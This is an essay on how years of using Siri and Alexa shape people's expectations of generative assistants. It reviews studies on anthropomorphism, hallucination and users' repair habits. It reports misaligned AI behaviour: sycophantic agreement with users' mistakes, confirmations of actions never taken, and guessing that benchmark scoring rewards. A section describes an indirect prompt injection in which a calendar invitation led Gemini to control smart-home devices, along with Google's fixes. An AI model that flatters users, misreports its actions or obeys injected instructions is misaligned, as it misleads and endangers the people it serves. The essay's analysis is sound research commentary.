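Someone who makes the first mistake has no reason to ask why the system chose this repairer over another. If the result is odd, they are likely to blame their own wording, as many of Luger and Sellen's less technical participants did with Siri. Even a plain household command can leave room for discretion. The Next Web mentions an Alexa+ tester who said it had turned off a fish tank's filter and killed the fish. The story doesn't include the tester's request. If it was something like "turn everything off", a person would have known to leave the filter running, and the owner's mistake would have been thinking that "everything" needed no interpretation.

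Someone who makes the second mistake may accept the repairer because they think Alexa was looking out for them, as a friend would. The software may have picked a good firm, but its choice also depends on which marketplace Amazon works with and which firms have signed up to it. Amazon and the firms may have made those decisions for reasons other than the owner's interests.

A person can make both mistakes at once. They can call Alexa "she", feel that she is on their side, and believe that she only does what she is told.

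Experience with command-based assistants seems more likely to encourage the first mistake. For years, one request usually produced one action, and people rephrased the request if the action was wrong. That routine didn't teach them to ask what the assistant had decided.

There is some case for the second mistake, though, since some users of the older assistants treated them much like people. But the assistants' voices, names and jokes probably explain much of this, and a new user of Alexa+ encounters all three on the first day. Amazon refers to Alexa+ as "she", compares talking to it with talking to "an insightful friend", and lets customers choose a "Sassy" personality. A decade of using the old Alexa may not add much to the effect of these features.

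This argument is based on how the products work. A simple test would be to have people with and without years of voice-assistant use delegate the same booking, then ask them to list everything the assistant had decided. Liu and colleagues didn't ask people in their ChatGPT study who they thought was making the choices.

### Machines, tools and companions

There is better evidence on what leads people to see a mind in a language model, and a short video can have some effect. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with American adults who had no specialist knowledge of AI or computing. In the first, in November 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 470 people to watch one of three videos or none.

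The videos all ran for less than five minutes and had the same narrator, introduction and explanation of how models learn from data. They differed in one part, which presented language models as machines (how they produce text), as tools (what they are good for) or as companions (social partners with intentions). These three presentations draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting a thing's behaviour, based on its physical workings, its purpose, or the beliefs and intentions one ascribes to it.

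Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities. The researchers used these ratings to sort the capacities into three groups.

| Average rating (1 to 7) | Companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 capacities | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive, such as remembering and reasoning | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, including having intentions and free will | 2.15 | 1.62 |
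| Physiological, such as feeling tired | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| How human-like models are overall | 2.62 | 2.15 |

The companion video raised the cognitive and emotional ratings by about half a point each. The overall effect remained when Chen and colleagues left out five capacities the video had mentioned, so people were not just repeating what they had heard. The machine and tool videos did not noticeably lower the ratings compared with no video.

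The emotional group is the most relevant to agency because it includes intentions and free will. Its average stayed near the bottom of the scale even after the companion video. It seems that most people will say a language model knows and remembers things, but not that it wants anything. This suggests that the strong form of the second mistake is uncommon, at least when a researcher asks about it directly, though people may still behave towards a friendly voice in ways they wouldn't defend in a survey.

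Seeing more of a mind in the models didn't make people trust them more. The companion group rated its trust in their outputs at 4.31 out of 7, compared with 4.77 for the tool group.

The second experiment, in August 2025, tested whether the videos changed what people did. The 604 participants answered eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to reach the stomach. They saw a response of about 100 words to each question, written by GPT-4o but presented as coming from "Theta", a fictitious language model. Half of the responses were wrong and, separately, half contradicted themselves. One said that it is possible to dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and then that diving there is completely banned.

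Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, and the video made almost no difference, with the four groups ranging from 74% to 77%. Contradictions made a big difference, as people agreed with 85% of the consistent responses and 62% of the contradictory ones. The gap was widest among those who had watched the machine video, at 87% and 57%.

Chen and colleagues suggest that thinking of language models as machines may help people stay vigilant. That is plausible, but the extra vigilance had no obvious benefit in this experiment. Half of the contradictory responses had the right answer, so someone who knew nothing about the subject and rejected more of these responses would make as many new mistakes as they avoided. Vigilance would help in ordinary use if contradictory responses are wrong more than half the time, which seems likely.

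The companion video again raised the ratings of mental capacities. Cognitive ratings were lower overall than nine months earlier, at 5.22 compared with 5.58 on the capacities that both experiments covered, while emotional ratings hardly changed. People may have become more familiar with the technology. But the researchers had screened the first sample by knowledge of AI and the second by how often people used language models, so the two groups may have been different. In the companion and tool groups, people who had already worked through Theta's responses gave lower cognitive ratings than those who hadn't, which is not surprising given how bad many of the responses were.

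So a message about what a language model is changed people's beliefs more than their reliance on its answers. This doesn't show whether the message would change how closely they check a booking, because a wrong booking costs money, unlike agreeing with a factual answer. The main analyses also don't divide participants by their experience with voice assistants. Years of setting timers may teach people to think of an assistant as a tool, but the study's closest equivalent, the five-minute tool video, is a weak substitute for that experience.

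### Who else takes part

Delegation can also bring in companies the user knows little about. For *Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 21 American chatbot users to try booking a hotel in New York, once with Google's Gemini and once with ChatGPT. Gemini searched through Google's own hotel service, and ChatGPT through a plug-in from the travel company Expedia. The participants used prompts and fake personal details supplied by the researchers, and stopped just before submitting the booking. They then drew a diagram of where they thought their information had gone and explained it to the researchers.

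For Gemini, the drawings fell into four mental models:

- **Key player** (4 people). Gemini does most of the work itself and exchanges information with Google along the way. People who trusted Google did not automatically trust Gemini.
- **Medium** (4 people). Gemini is a window through which the user deals with Google, and Google arranges the booking. Trust in Google extended to Gemini.
- **Representation** (4 people). Gemini and Google are the same thing, so people trusted or distrusted them together.
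- **Agent** (9 people). Gemini passes the request straight to the hotel service, and Google as a company doesn't appear in the drawing.

"Agent" here means a go-between, not a system with a lot of agency. All 21 participants drew ChatGPT as an agent in this sense and left out OpenAI, which runs it. Wang and colleagues consider all four models incomplete or inaccurate.

The researchers asked how data flowed, not who chose the hotels, but the questions are related because people can't hold a company responsible for a choice if they don't know it took part. One participant thought that Google, not Gemini, had produced the list of hotels. Another considered Google and Gemini a single entity. If the list had been poor, these participants would have had different ideas about what had gone wrong.

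Twenty of the 21 participants had privacy concerns about Gemini, but only five had them about ChatGPT. This is unexpected, since earlier research had found that people worry less when one company provides the whole service. Wang and colleagues link the difference to people's simpler and more consistent model of ChatGPT, but their own results give some reason to doubt this. Of the nine people who held the agent model for both services, eight worried about Gemini and only three about ChatGPT, so the model can't explain the difference in their case.

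Google's reputation may explain more of it. Several participants assumed that Google stores people's data and uses it to sell them things, and one cited years of privacy problems. Gemini also appeared to complete the reservation itself, while ChatGPT gave people a link to finish booking on Expedia, a site many of them already knew.

These interviews took place around the time Google renamed its chatbot from Bard to Gemini, when both services could do far less than they can now. The researchers also asked participants about their experience with typed chatbots, not with Siri or Alexa.

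Participants noticed the Expedia logo in ChatGPT and inferred that another company was involved. Most overlooked the Google Hotels logo in Gemini, apparently because they saw it as part of Google. A speaker without a screen can't show a logo at all. If Alexa+ says only that someone will come about the oven on Tuesday, the owner may not find out that Thumbtack was involved until it sends them a message. Longtime Alexa users may be the least likely to wonder whether another company is involved, because on the old system they often had to open a company's skill by name before it could do anything for them.

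## Misjudging how the system fails

People who used Siri or Alexa for years learned to recognize when the assistant failed. It misheard a word, ran the wrong function or said it couldn't help, and the user usually noticed within seconds. Generative assistants can still fail in these ways, but their failures can also sound like successful responses, and a user who is waiting for "Sorry, I don't know that one" may miss them.

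### Failures without a warning

The best known of these failures is the invented fact. A language model that hasn't learned a particular date or name can be as likely to produce a wrong one as the right one, and the sentence around it sounds the same either way. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They also asked three popular chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation. Each gave a wrong title and a wrong year.

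When a request leaves something open, an assistant may also settle on one interpretation without saying so, and can end up answering a slightly different question from the one the user meant. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Where rules differ between the four nations of the UK, several models presented one nation's rules as if they applied everywhere. When the consumer group Which? asked, "Do I need travel insurance?", ChatGPT made a similar error, saying it was mandatory for visits to Europe's Schengen countries. That requirement applies only to people travelling with a visa, which UK residents don't need.

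A third kind of failure is reporting an action that never happened. For example, an assistant may say that a fan is set to switch off when no software has scheduled it. This can happen because a language model writes its confirmation separately from the tool call. Makers can guard against it by checking the reply against the record of tool calls. This account is an inference from how the systems work, not a documented incident.

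Models also sometimes fail to correct a user's mistake. In a question about ISAs (British tax-free savings accounts), Which? deliberately gave the annual allowance as £25,000 instead of £20,000. The news site TechRound reports that ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot both answered confidently without correcting the figure, and that someone who followed their guidance could have broken the tax rules.

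One reason is that the model builds on text that includes the mistake. Another is that developers tune models partly on which replies people prefer, and people often prefer agreement. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examines a related behaviour, in which a model drops its answer when the user objects. The study tested 13 versions of open models at successive stages of training. The behaviour was largely absent from models that had only learned to imitate text, but every model with later training did it.

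Finally, an error can spread through a conversation because the model's earlier replies become part of its input. If an assistant helping with a dinner plans for four guests instead of six, the recipe, the shopping list and the grocery order will all be a third too small. They will also be consistent with one another, which makes the mistake harder to spot. Kalai and colleagues list such "snowballing effects" among the reasons earlier researchers had proposed for why models make things up. The old Alexa started afresh with each request, which annoyed people but kept most errors from spreading this way.

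### Why a model guesses

Kalai and colleagues trace invented facts to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate a huge amount of text. They show that this imitation leads to errors even if the text contains none.

Their proof compares writing with an easier task, which is to sort statements into valid and false ones, given an equal mix of both. Any model that writes text can also do the sorting, by accepting a statement as valid if it gives that statement a probability above a certain cut-off. The two error rates are then related by

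$$
\text{err}_{\text{writing}} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sorting}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta
$$

|𝒱| is the number of valid statements and |ℰ| is the number of false ones. The last term, δ, measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training text and is normally small after this stage.

A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so a model that never saw the date can do no better than a coin toss at telling the right date from a wrong one. The formula's middle term is tiny because there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. The formula then gives an error rate close to 1 for writing these birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model that has just finished this stage should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

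The result doesn't mean that every model must make things up. A model that always answered "I don't know" would never do so, but it would imitate human writing poorly.

In the second stage, developers tune the model, often to reduce such errors. But they judge progress largely by tests that give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing is always the better strategy. Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

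They propose stating a confidence level *t* in the instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. Guessing then pays only when

$$
p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad \text{that is, when } p > t
$$

When *t* is 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. A random guess at a birthday, which had a small positive value under the old scoring, would now lose almost nine points on average.

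The argument about test scores is persuasive, but it is based on reasoning about incentives. Kalai and colleagues didn't train models under both kinds of scoring and compare the results.

Research by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, suggests one reason a model may make up answers. According to Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say “I don't know”?* (2026), the model studied had an internal circuit for "I don't know" that was on by default until a familiar name switched it off. Sometimes the name was familiar but the model lacked the answer, so it made one up. If this is typical, the riskiest questions may be about people and places a model has learned only a little about, since it would be more likely to decline questions about completely unfamiliar ones.

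### What has changed in newer models

Some newer models decline to answer far more often, but others still guess. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 test of factual recall by Artificial Analysis, rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and doesn't penalise refusals, which is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly (68%), but Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best overall score, 54 to Claude's 46.

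The published figures explain why, assuming that the overall score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Out of 100 questions, Claude Fable 5.1 got 68 right and 22 wrong, and declined or only partly answered the other 10. Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59 right and 5 wrong, and declined or only partly answered more than a third. So when Gemini gave a full answer, it was right about 93% of the time, compared with 76% for Claude.

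Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest "hallucination rate", at 4%. The rate covers only the questions the model failed to get right. It answered 4% of those wrongly and declined or partly answered the rest.

These figures are a poor guide to how often a speaker will get a household question wrong, because Artificial Analysis removed the questions that most models could already answer. An assistant that searches the web should also do better, although Kalai and colleagues point out that the scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing. The figures do show that whether a model refuses to answer now depends partly on how the company builds it, and a speaker's owner usually can't tell which approach the company has taken.

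Other failures have become more or less common over time. A Stanford study, described in Russian by Губайловский in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, repeated the original prompts for 50 widely cited quirks of language models on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half the quirks had all but disappeared, and the newest models hardly ever invented references to research papers. But three quirks had grown stronger, including the tendency to agree with the user. OpenAI encountered this problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the chatbot was praising even harmful ideas. The company admitted that it had relied too heavily on users' immediate ratings. People who have heard that chatbots make up sources may therefore watch for invented references, which are now rarer, and overlook the chatbot's growing tendency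 to agree with them.

### Instructions hidden in content

A language model receives the user's request, the developer's instructions and any email or web page it reads as one stream of text. Developers train models to treat these differently, but the training doesn't always work, and a model may follow an instruction that someone else has placed in a document. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

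In 2025, researchers from Tel Aviv University, the Technion and the security company SafeBreach showed that a calendar invitation could make Google's Gemini operate devices in a home. The devices included lights and windows, according to Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home*. Android Authority reports that the study covered 14 attack scenarios, some of which also involved Google Assistant.

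The researchers had reported their findings to Google in February, before presenting them, and worked with the company on fixes. TMCnet's *Hackers Exploit Google Gemini to Hijack Smart Home Devices* lists filters that look for suspicious text, changes that help Gemini flag risky output, and a requirement that users confirm sensitive actions. Google had already set some limits by November 2024, when *Control your smart home devices with the Gemini mobile app on Android* (Willison, 2024) noted that Gemini could not perform some actions on locks, gates, cameras and garage doors. These measures reduce the risk without removing it. Engadget describes such attacks as "exceedingly rare" but difficult to defend against.

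Someone used to a command-based assistant would probably find this failure the hardest to recognise. On those assistants, an action normally followed from something a person had said aloud or set up in advance. If the lights go out after Gemini reads a calendar, the owner is more likely to suspect the bulb or the wiring than an invitation in the calendar.

The old assistants sometimes responded to speech that wasn't meant for them. Mahmood and colleagues counted 15 accidental activations in their recordings of Alexa. Participants reacted aloud to 40% of these, compared with about 14% of errors overall, so accidental activations drew more attention than errors usually did.

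### Old repairs for new failures

Users try to repair an error only when they suspect one, and many errors go unnoticed. People sometimes follow incorrect automated advice because they "overlook cues signalling errors", according to the second International AI Safety Report (February 2026), quoted in Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*.

When people who learned on Siri or Alexa do suspect a failure, they habitually repeat the request, shorten it, speak more clearly or reword it. The table shows what each habit is likely to achieve. Most entries follow from how the systems work. How much longtime users rely on these habits with generative assistants remains an open question.

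| Failure | Repeat | Shorten | Speak clearly | Reword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misheard word | Sometimes helps | Can help | Sometimes helps | Helps if the new words are easier to recognise |
| Wrong function | Rarely helps | Can help if the keywords stay in | No effect | Sometimes helps |
| Refusal | Rarely helps | Rarely helps | No effect | Helps only if the function exists |
| Invented fact | Brings the same error, a new one or the right answer | May remove useful detail | No effect | Changes the answer more often than repeating does |
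| Action reported but not taken | May get the job done, or done twice | No effect | No effect | Can help if the user asks what is currently set |
| Different question answered | Often brings the same answer | Makes it worse | No effect | Helps if the user adds the missing detail |
| User's mistake accepted | Repeats the mistake | Helps if the mistake drops out | No effect | Helps if the new wording leaves the mistake out |
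| Error carried forward | Little effect while the error stays in the conversation | Little effect | No effect | Helps if the user points out the error |
| Hidden instructions followed | May set them off again | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Speaking clearly does no harm, but it helps only with mishearing, so it rarely helps with the newer failures. Repeating a request can also fix mishearing. Mahmood and colleagues counted 373 repetitions, and the next attempt fixed 35% of the errors in which Alexa had transcribed the words wrongly. Users could tell from the result whether repeating had worked. That can be harder to tell after a system invents a fact, because the second answer may sound just as good as the first.

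Current models sometimes change their answers even to easy questions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts, arranged in groups of four close variants. The top five models got between 96% and 98% of prompts right on a single try. But they got every variant right on every repeat in only 85.8% of groups on average. The best of them, which Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, identifies as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. Given several attempts, the top five could solve something in every group, so most of the gap comes from inconsistency rather than inability.

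The test probably exaggerates the problem for someone talking to a smart speaker, because Kelly and colleagues built it from prompts that at least one leading model had failed, and 73% of the wrong answers involved interpreting pictures. Still, asking again can change a right answer to a wrong one, or the reverse.

If a model gives three different dates when asked repeatedly for the same person's birthday, that is strong evidence that it is guessing, because a model that had learned the date would normally give the same one each time. Matching answers are weaker evidence that the answer is right, because an error that comes from an outdated web page or a common misconception may appear every time. Someone used to Alexa might also assume that the latest answer is the corrected one, since people stopped repeating a request to Alexa once it had worked.

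Asking again later doesn't always settle which answer is right either. In the first five months of a separate trial, Full Fact identified 39 major errors by chatbots asked about false claims circulating online. Most of the models it asked wrongly identified an AI-generated picture of an aircraft window as real. When the fact-checkers tried again days later, some chatbots gave correct answers, often citing Full Fact's own articles, while others still gave wrong information. A user who got two different answers a few days apart would have had to check the sources to know which to believe.

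*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compared rewording a question with repeating it, using four older or smaller models and three sets of questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, rewording was more likely to change whether the answer was right. Asking in five different wordings, rather than five times in the same words, raised the chance of at least one right answer by 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points, but lowered the chance that all five were right by 0.5 to 11.3 points. Rewording is therefore a good way to get at least one right answer, but the user still has to work out which one it is.

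Shortening requests is the habit most likely to backfire. Someone who asks about "voter ID rules" and leaves out "in Scotland" may get an answer for the wrong nation. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, found that chatbots answered questions about public services less accurately when researchers made their answers more concise, but the experiment didn't test shorter questions.

People also object to errors. "No" was the most common spoken reaction in Mahmood and colleagues' recordings, and the old Alexa often failed to register what people said after a mistake. A generative assistant may instead accept an objection even when its answer was right. Yao and colleagues found that when the user's objection named an alternative answer, most of the models with later training gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. A user who wrongly believes that the pharmacy closes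 at eight rather than six may therefore "correct" a right answer and hear the assistant apologise. When users tried to repair an error on the old system, a changed result was usually a sign of progress, but a generative assistant may change its answer only because the user sounded certain.

### Silent failures on the old assistants

Command-based assistants also failed without reporting an error, such as when they played the wrong version of a song or misheard the time and set an alarm for the wrong hour.

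Some of the wrong answers that Mahmood and colleagues recorded closely resemble the newer failures. When one man asked where Joe Biden's father had been educated, Alexa said "This might answer your question" and named the universities Biden himself had attended. He also asked which cancer aspartame causes, according to recent literature from the US Food and Drug Administration. Alexa read out a general statement about what causes cancer, credited to the Mayo Clinic. He noticed, and called it "a circular idiot", but a less attentive listener could have taken the first reply as the answer.

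Generative assistants don't always guess. Amazon says that Alexa+ asks for details when it can't interpret a request, and the scores for Google's Gemini 4 models show that a language model can decline to answer when it lacks the information. In Full Fact's ten-week test, the models answered many questions accurately, and none repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive civic questions. The old Alexa started the repair itself in fewer than 5% of errors, usually by asking for a missing part of the request, but those repairs succeeded more often than the ones users started. If generative assistants ask such questions more often, they could resolve some errors that the old design left users to fix alone.

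The two designs therefore differ in degree, largely in how well a wrong reply fits the request. When the old Alexa misheard "fifteen minutes" as "fifty", its templated reply typically repeated the number it had used, so an attentive user could catch the mistake. When it answered a question about Joe Biden's family with a description of a virus, anyone could tell that something had gone wrong. A generative system that invents a birthday still gives the user a date, as requested, so the error is harder to notice.

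## Other sources of users' expectations, and whether experience corrects them

People who have never owned a smart speaker can also believe an invented date or fail to notice that an assistant has answered the wrong question. If they make these mistakes as often as longtime Alexa users, command-based assistants aren't the cause. At least five other sources could shape what people expect of a generative assistant, and most users have experience with several. The predictions in the table are based mainly on how each source works.

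| Source | Error it predicts | Does experience with Siri or Alexa predict the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines | Asking in keywords, and taking a composed answer for a fact found on a web page | Yes for keywords; but searchers are used to comparing several results, while Alexa gave one answer |
| Conversation with people | Assuming that a system that does hard things can do easy ones, and that it will hesitate when unsure | No for the first, because Alexa's functions were separate; yes for the second |
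| Product names and marketing | Expecting whatever the advertising promised | Mostly the opposite, because regular users learned to ask for little |
| Public talk about AI | Reading good or bad intentions into the system | Not much, because timers and weather reports rarely raise questions of motive |
| Use of chatbots | Expecting a new assistant to be as good, or as bad, as the last chatbot | Mostly the opposite for range and memory |

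The sources overlap most on silent failures, where a system gives a wrong answer with no sign that it's wrong. A person who doesn't know a birthday usually says so, and the old Alexa often said it couldn't help. Either experience could teach someone to assume that a fluent answer is correct, so evidence that people miss silent failures can't show which experience led them to. If voice assistants were the cause, their longtime users would miss more of these failures than other people do.

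Search engines may shape users' expectations as much as voice assistants do. In Liu and colleagues' ChatGPT study, behaviour differed more between heavy and light users of search engines than between heavy and light users of voice assistants.

### Judging a machine like a person

Conversation with other people is the best-supported alternative to voice assistants as a source of users' expectations. In the experiments reported in *Human Learning about AI* (2024), ChatGPT's success on maths problems was unrelated to how hard people find them. Participants still relied heavily on human difficulty to predict which ones it would solve, and continued to do so after seeing many results. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) similarly reports that people expected an AI's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

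Experience with the old Alexa's separate functions might even protect people from this mistake, but neither study's main findings separate people by that experience.

The participants in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* also expected GPT-4o to choose as they would. For example, people who gave more money to a stranger tended to predict that the model would give more too. In a follow-up, 300 new people predicted what other participants would choose, and projected their own preferences onto people about as strongly as the first group had onto the model. People in the first group who had used generative AI more did not predict GPT-4o's choices any better.

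The paper's theoretical model shows how this can cost people something when they delegate. In a simplified version, *b* is how far the AI's choice lies from the one the user would want, and the harm is *b*². The user believes the distance is only *rb*, where *r* is between 0 and 1, and delegates when

$$
r^2b^2 < \min(\sigma^2, c)
$$

Here σ² is the average harm from choosing without research, and *c* is the effort of researching properly, in the same units as harm. Suppose *r* is 0.5, σ² is 100 and *c* is 90. If *b* is 22, the user expects a harm of 121 from delegating, so they do the research themselves, with an effort of 90. If a better model lowers *b* to 18, the user expects a harm of 81 and delegates, but the actual harm is 324, so they are worse off than with the weaker model.

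A user who thinks of an assistant as a switch would make a different error. They wouldn't realise that it was choosing anything, so they wouldn't expect it to share their taste.

### What a description does

Names and marketing can change people's opinion of a system without changing the system. *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) reports the classic experiment, from two years before ChatGPT, in which people planned a trip from Montreal with a travel chatbot. The "chatbot" was really one of five customer-support workers typing replies from a database of flights and hotels. This method, known as Wizard of Oz, let the researchers keep the quality of the service roughly constant.

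Before the chat, four groups of participants each read a sentence comparing the bot to a different character, and a fifth group read no comparison. The researchers had chosen the characters using other people's ratings of how warm and how competent a bot like each one would seem. A "trained professional travel assistant" was rated warm and competent, a "shrewd travel executive" competent but cold, a "toddler" warm but not competent, and an "inexperienced teenager" neither. The workers didn't know what each participant had read. The researchers excluded 13 people who suspected the bot was a human, which left 140 participants.

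The last row of the table comes from a separate study, in which 80 people read a description but never chatted.

| Average rating (1 to 5) | Low-competence description | High-competence description |
|---|---|---|
| Expected usability | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability after the chat | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Intention to keep using the bot | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Willingness to cooperate with it | 4.39 | 3.69 |
| Interest in trying it | 1.50 | 2.95 |

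Modest descriptions made people like the bot more after using it, but also made them less willing to try it. Khadpe and colleagues explain the first result with contrast theory, which holds that people judge an experience by how much it differs from what they expected. In a further test with five warm characters, only the toddler character gained much from low expectations.

By contrast, people who read a warm description were more willing to cooperate with the bot (4.23 against 3.85). They also wrote more (101 words per conversation against 82) and asked more exploratory questions. In the study without a chat, warm descriptions also attracted more interest. The paper reports an extra boost from combining warmth with competence, but the test statistic it gives (F = 1.54) is too small to support that.

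The group that read no comparison had an average expectation of 2.99, close to the high-competence groups. So nine years after Siri's launch, these Americans did not start out with low expectations of a conversational system. Perhaps disappointment with Siri had not spread to other products, or they had never been disappointed. The researchers didn't test the effect of prior experience.

If the results carry over to Alexa+, owners who associate the name with kitchen timers would be slow to try new things but pleased when they did. That fits the Nest Mini owner who resisted Gemini for Home and then liked it. But in the experiment, a competent human gave the answers, and chats lasted only 15 to 20 minutes. Owners with low expectations won't be pleasantly surprised if the assistant fails at basic tasks such as stopping the music.

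### Beliefs planted beforehand

A description of a generative system can also change what the system says. MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* describes a 2023 experiment in which Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed this. They told each of 310 people that a mental-health chatbot had no motives, that it cared about their well-being, or that it had malicious intentions and would try to deceive them. Each person then talked to the chatbot for up to about half an hour. Half of each group used a chatbot built on GPT-3, an early large language model, and the other half used a version of ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s.

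Of the people told that the chatbot was caring, 88% came to see it that way, and 79% of those told that it had no motives saw it as neutral. Only 44% of those told that it was manipulative believed it. People who expected a caring chatbot rated its advice more highly. They also wrote to it more warmly, so the model replied more warmly, and the difference grew as the conversation went on.

Published accounts disagree about the effects with ELIZA. MIT News reports that they were stronger with GPT-3 than with ELIZA, while Scientific American's *The Assumptions You Bring into Conversation with an AI Bot Influence What* reports that they were absent with ELIZA. Both accounts are consistent with how the programs work, because ELIZA's fixed script leaves less room for the user's tone to influence the reply.

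The same loop could preserve habits from the old Alexa. Someone who expects little of the assistant makes a short request, gets a generic answer, and concludes that it can't do better. This is an inference, because the experiment dealt with beliefs about motives, not ability, and covered only a single session.

Outside the laboratory, such beliefs may come from films and news stories. In Scientific American, Pataranutaporn credits his positive view of AI to *Doraemon*, a cartoon about a robot cat that helps a struggling schoolboy. Like the companion video in Chen and colleagues' study, such stories would mainly lead people to misjudge an AI's intentions. They don't obviously explain why people would speak in keywords or expect the same words to bring the same result, so those two habits are better places to look for the influence of voice assistants.

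### How quickly people adapt

If experience corrects expectations, their source matters less, since a few weeks with Alexa+ would correct those formed over years with Alexa. People do very quickly change how they talk to assistants. Mahmood, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *User Interaction Patterns and Breakdowns in Conversing with LLM-Powered Voice Assistants*, connected GPT-3.5 to an Echo Dot and watched 20 people use it. On average, the participants had moderate experience with phone assistants such as Siri and less with smart speakers.

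Each person worked through three scenarios. In one they pretended to be ill, starting with a cough, and asked about causes and medicines. In another they planned a free afternoon and evening in Edinburgh. In the third they debated whether universities should have their own police, with an assistant that the researchers had instructed to disagree.

Participants soon relied on the assistant to follow the conversation, asking vague follow-up questions such as "where can I get dinner?", which the old Alexa would probably have handled badly. The assistant also coped well with mishearing. Once, the speech recognizer turned a question about the Makars Mash Bar and its menu into "the makers Nascar what they deserve", but the model still described the right restaurant. Alexa misheard people, cut them off or caught only part of what they said 307 times, and 58 of these errors led to a misunderstanding.

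After a breakdown, people often went back to spelling everything out. When the connection failed after the dinner question, that participant asked for dinner "near National Museum of Scotland". Once the assistant worked again, participants typically returned to their looser style. Some restarted the whole task after the Alexa skill had closed, although the system had kept the conversation. Mahmood and colleagues take this as a sign that these participants saw the assistant as a tool with no memory of the task. That matches what people learned from the old Alexa, but restarting is also a sensible response to a program that has just crashed. One participant repeated some symptoms because it wasn't clear whether the assistant had registered them.

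In the medical scenario, the assistant answered 15 requests for a specific medicine with a warning and no name. Participants moved on in nine of these cases. In the other six, they repeated or reworded the question, and the assistant then tended to answer. One participant told the assistant that the pharmacist wanted its opinion, asked again, and eventually got the names of three brands of cough medicine. Users who learned from the old Alexa that retrying after a refusal seldom helps will give up too early. But users who learn that retrying can work may talk an assistant out of a refusal that was there for a good reason.

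The study can't show whether people learned to catch wrong answers, because the researchers checked only whether the model had understood the request. The study also had no comparison group without voice-assistant experience, and the participants knew from the start that they were talking to a language model.

Broader beliefs seem to change more slowly. Mahmood's later home recordings showed no improvement in error repair over a month, and the two studies of human-like expectations found that those expectations survived contrary evidence. However, *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (2021) cites research on a word-guessing game in which players revised their ideas about an AI after it behaved unexpectedly. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* describes an experiment with estimation tasks in which people gave ChatGPT's advice less weight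 when its explanation hinted that the advice might be poor. People had a noticeable cue in both cases. When an AI fails without such a cue, users can learn from the failure only if they check the output.

### Reactions to new versions

Even an expectation that experience has corrected can go out of date when the company changes the model. For *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026) collected 668,063 Reddit posts about chatbots from October 2022 to December 2025. They used language models to identify any company or model each post mentioned, whether its tone was positive or negative, and its themes. They compared posts from before and after each release.

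After OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, the share of posts about a gap between expectations and reality rose by 19.4 percentage points, the largest change in any theme. OpenAI had demonstrated a model that people could interrupt and talk to in real time, but many users couldn't yet get those features. Marketing is the obvious source of this expectation, since years of giving Siri short commands would hardly have led people to demand a fluent spoken conversation.

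When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT, the share of negative posts rose by 10.3 percentage points. People complained about a forced upgrade, lost features and inconsistent behaviour, much as some Prime members did when Amazon moved them to Alexa+. These ChatGPT users' expectations came at least partly from an earlier chatbot. So anger at a forced upgrade isn't good evidence of a clash between command-based and generative designs, since people can also get angry when one generative model replaces another.

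Many of the complaints became less common after the release of GPT-5.1. Users may have adjusted, OpenAI may have fixed what bothered them, or the angriest people may have stopped posting. Rahimzadeh and colleagues measured posts and did not follow individuals, so the average mood in their data could change a great deal just because different people were posting. For example, posts that mentioned only DeepSeek's models rose from 119 before the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 to 2,253 after it, so most of the later posts probably came from people who hadn't been part of the discussion before.

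### From chatbots back to speakers

Chatbot use can raise or lower expectations. *CompanionSim* (2026) reports a survey-based experiment in which American participants who used AI more often gave chatbots higher trust ratings, though people who trust AI may use it more. All participants in *Behavior Latticing* (2026) used language models frequently, and one liked an action that an AI agent proposed but doubted, from past experience, that the agent could carry it out.

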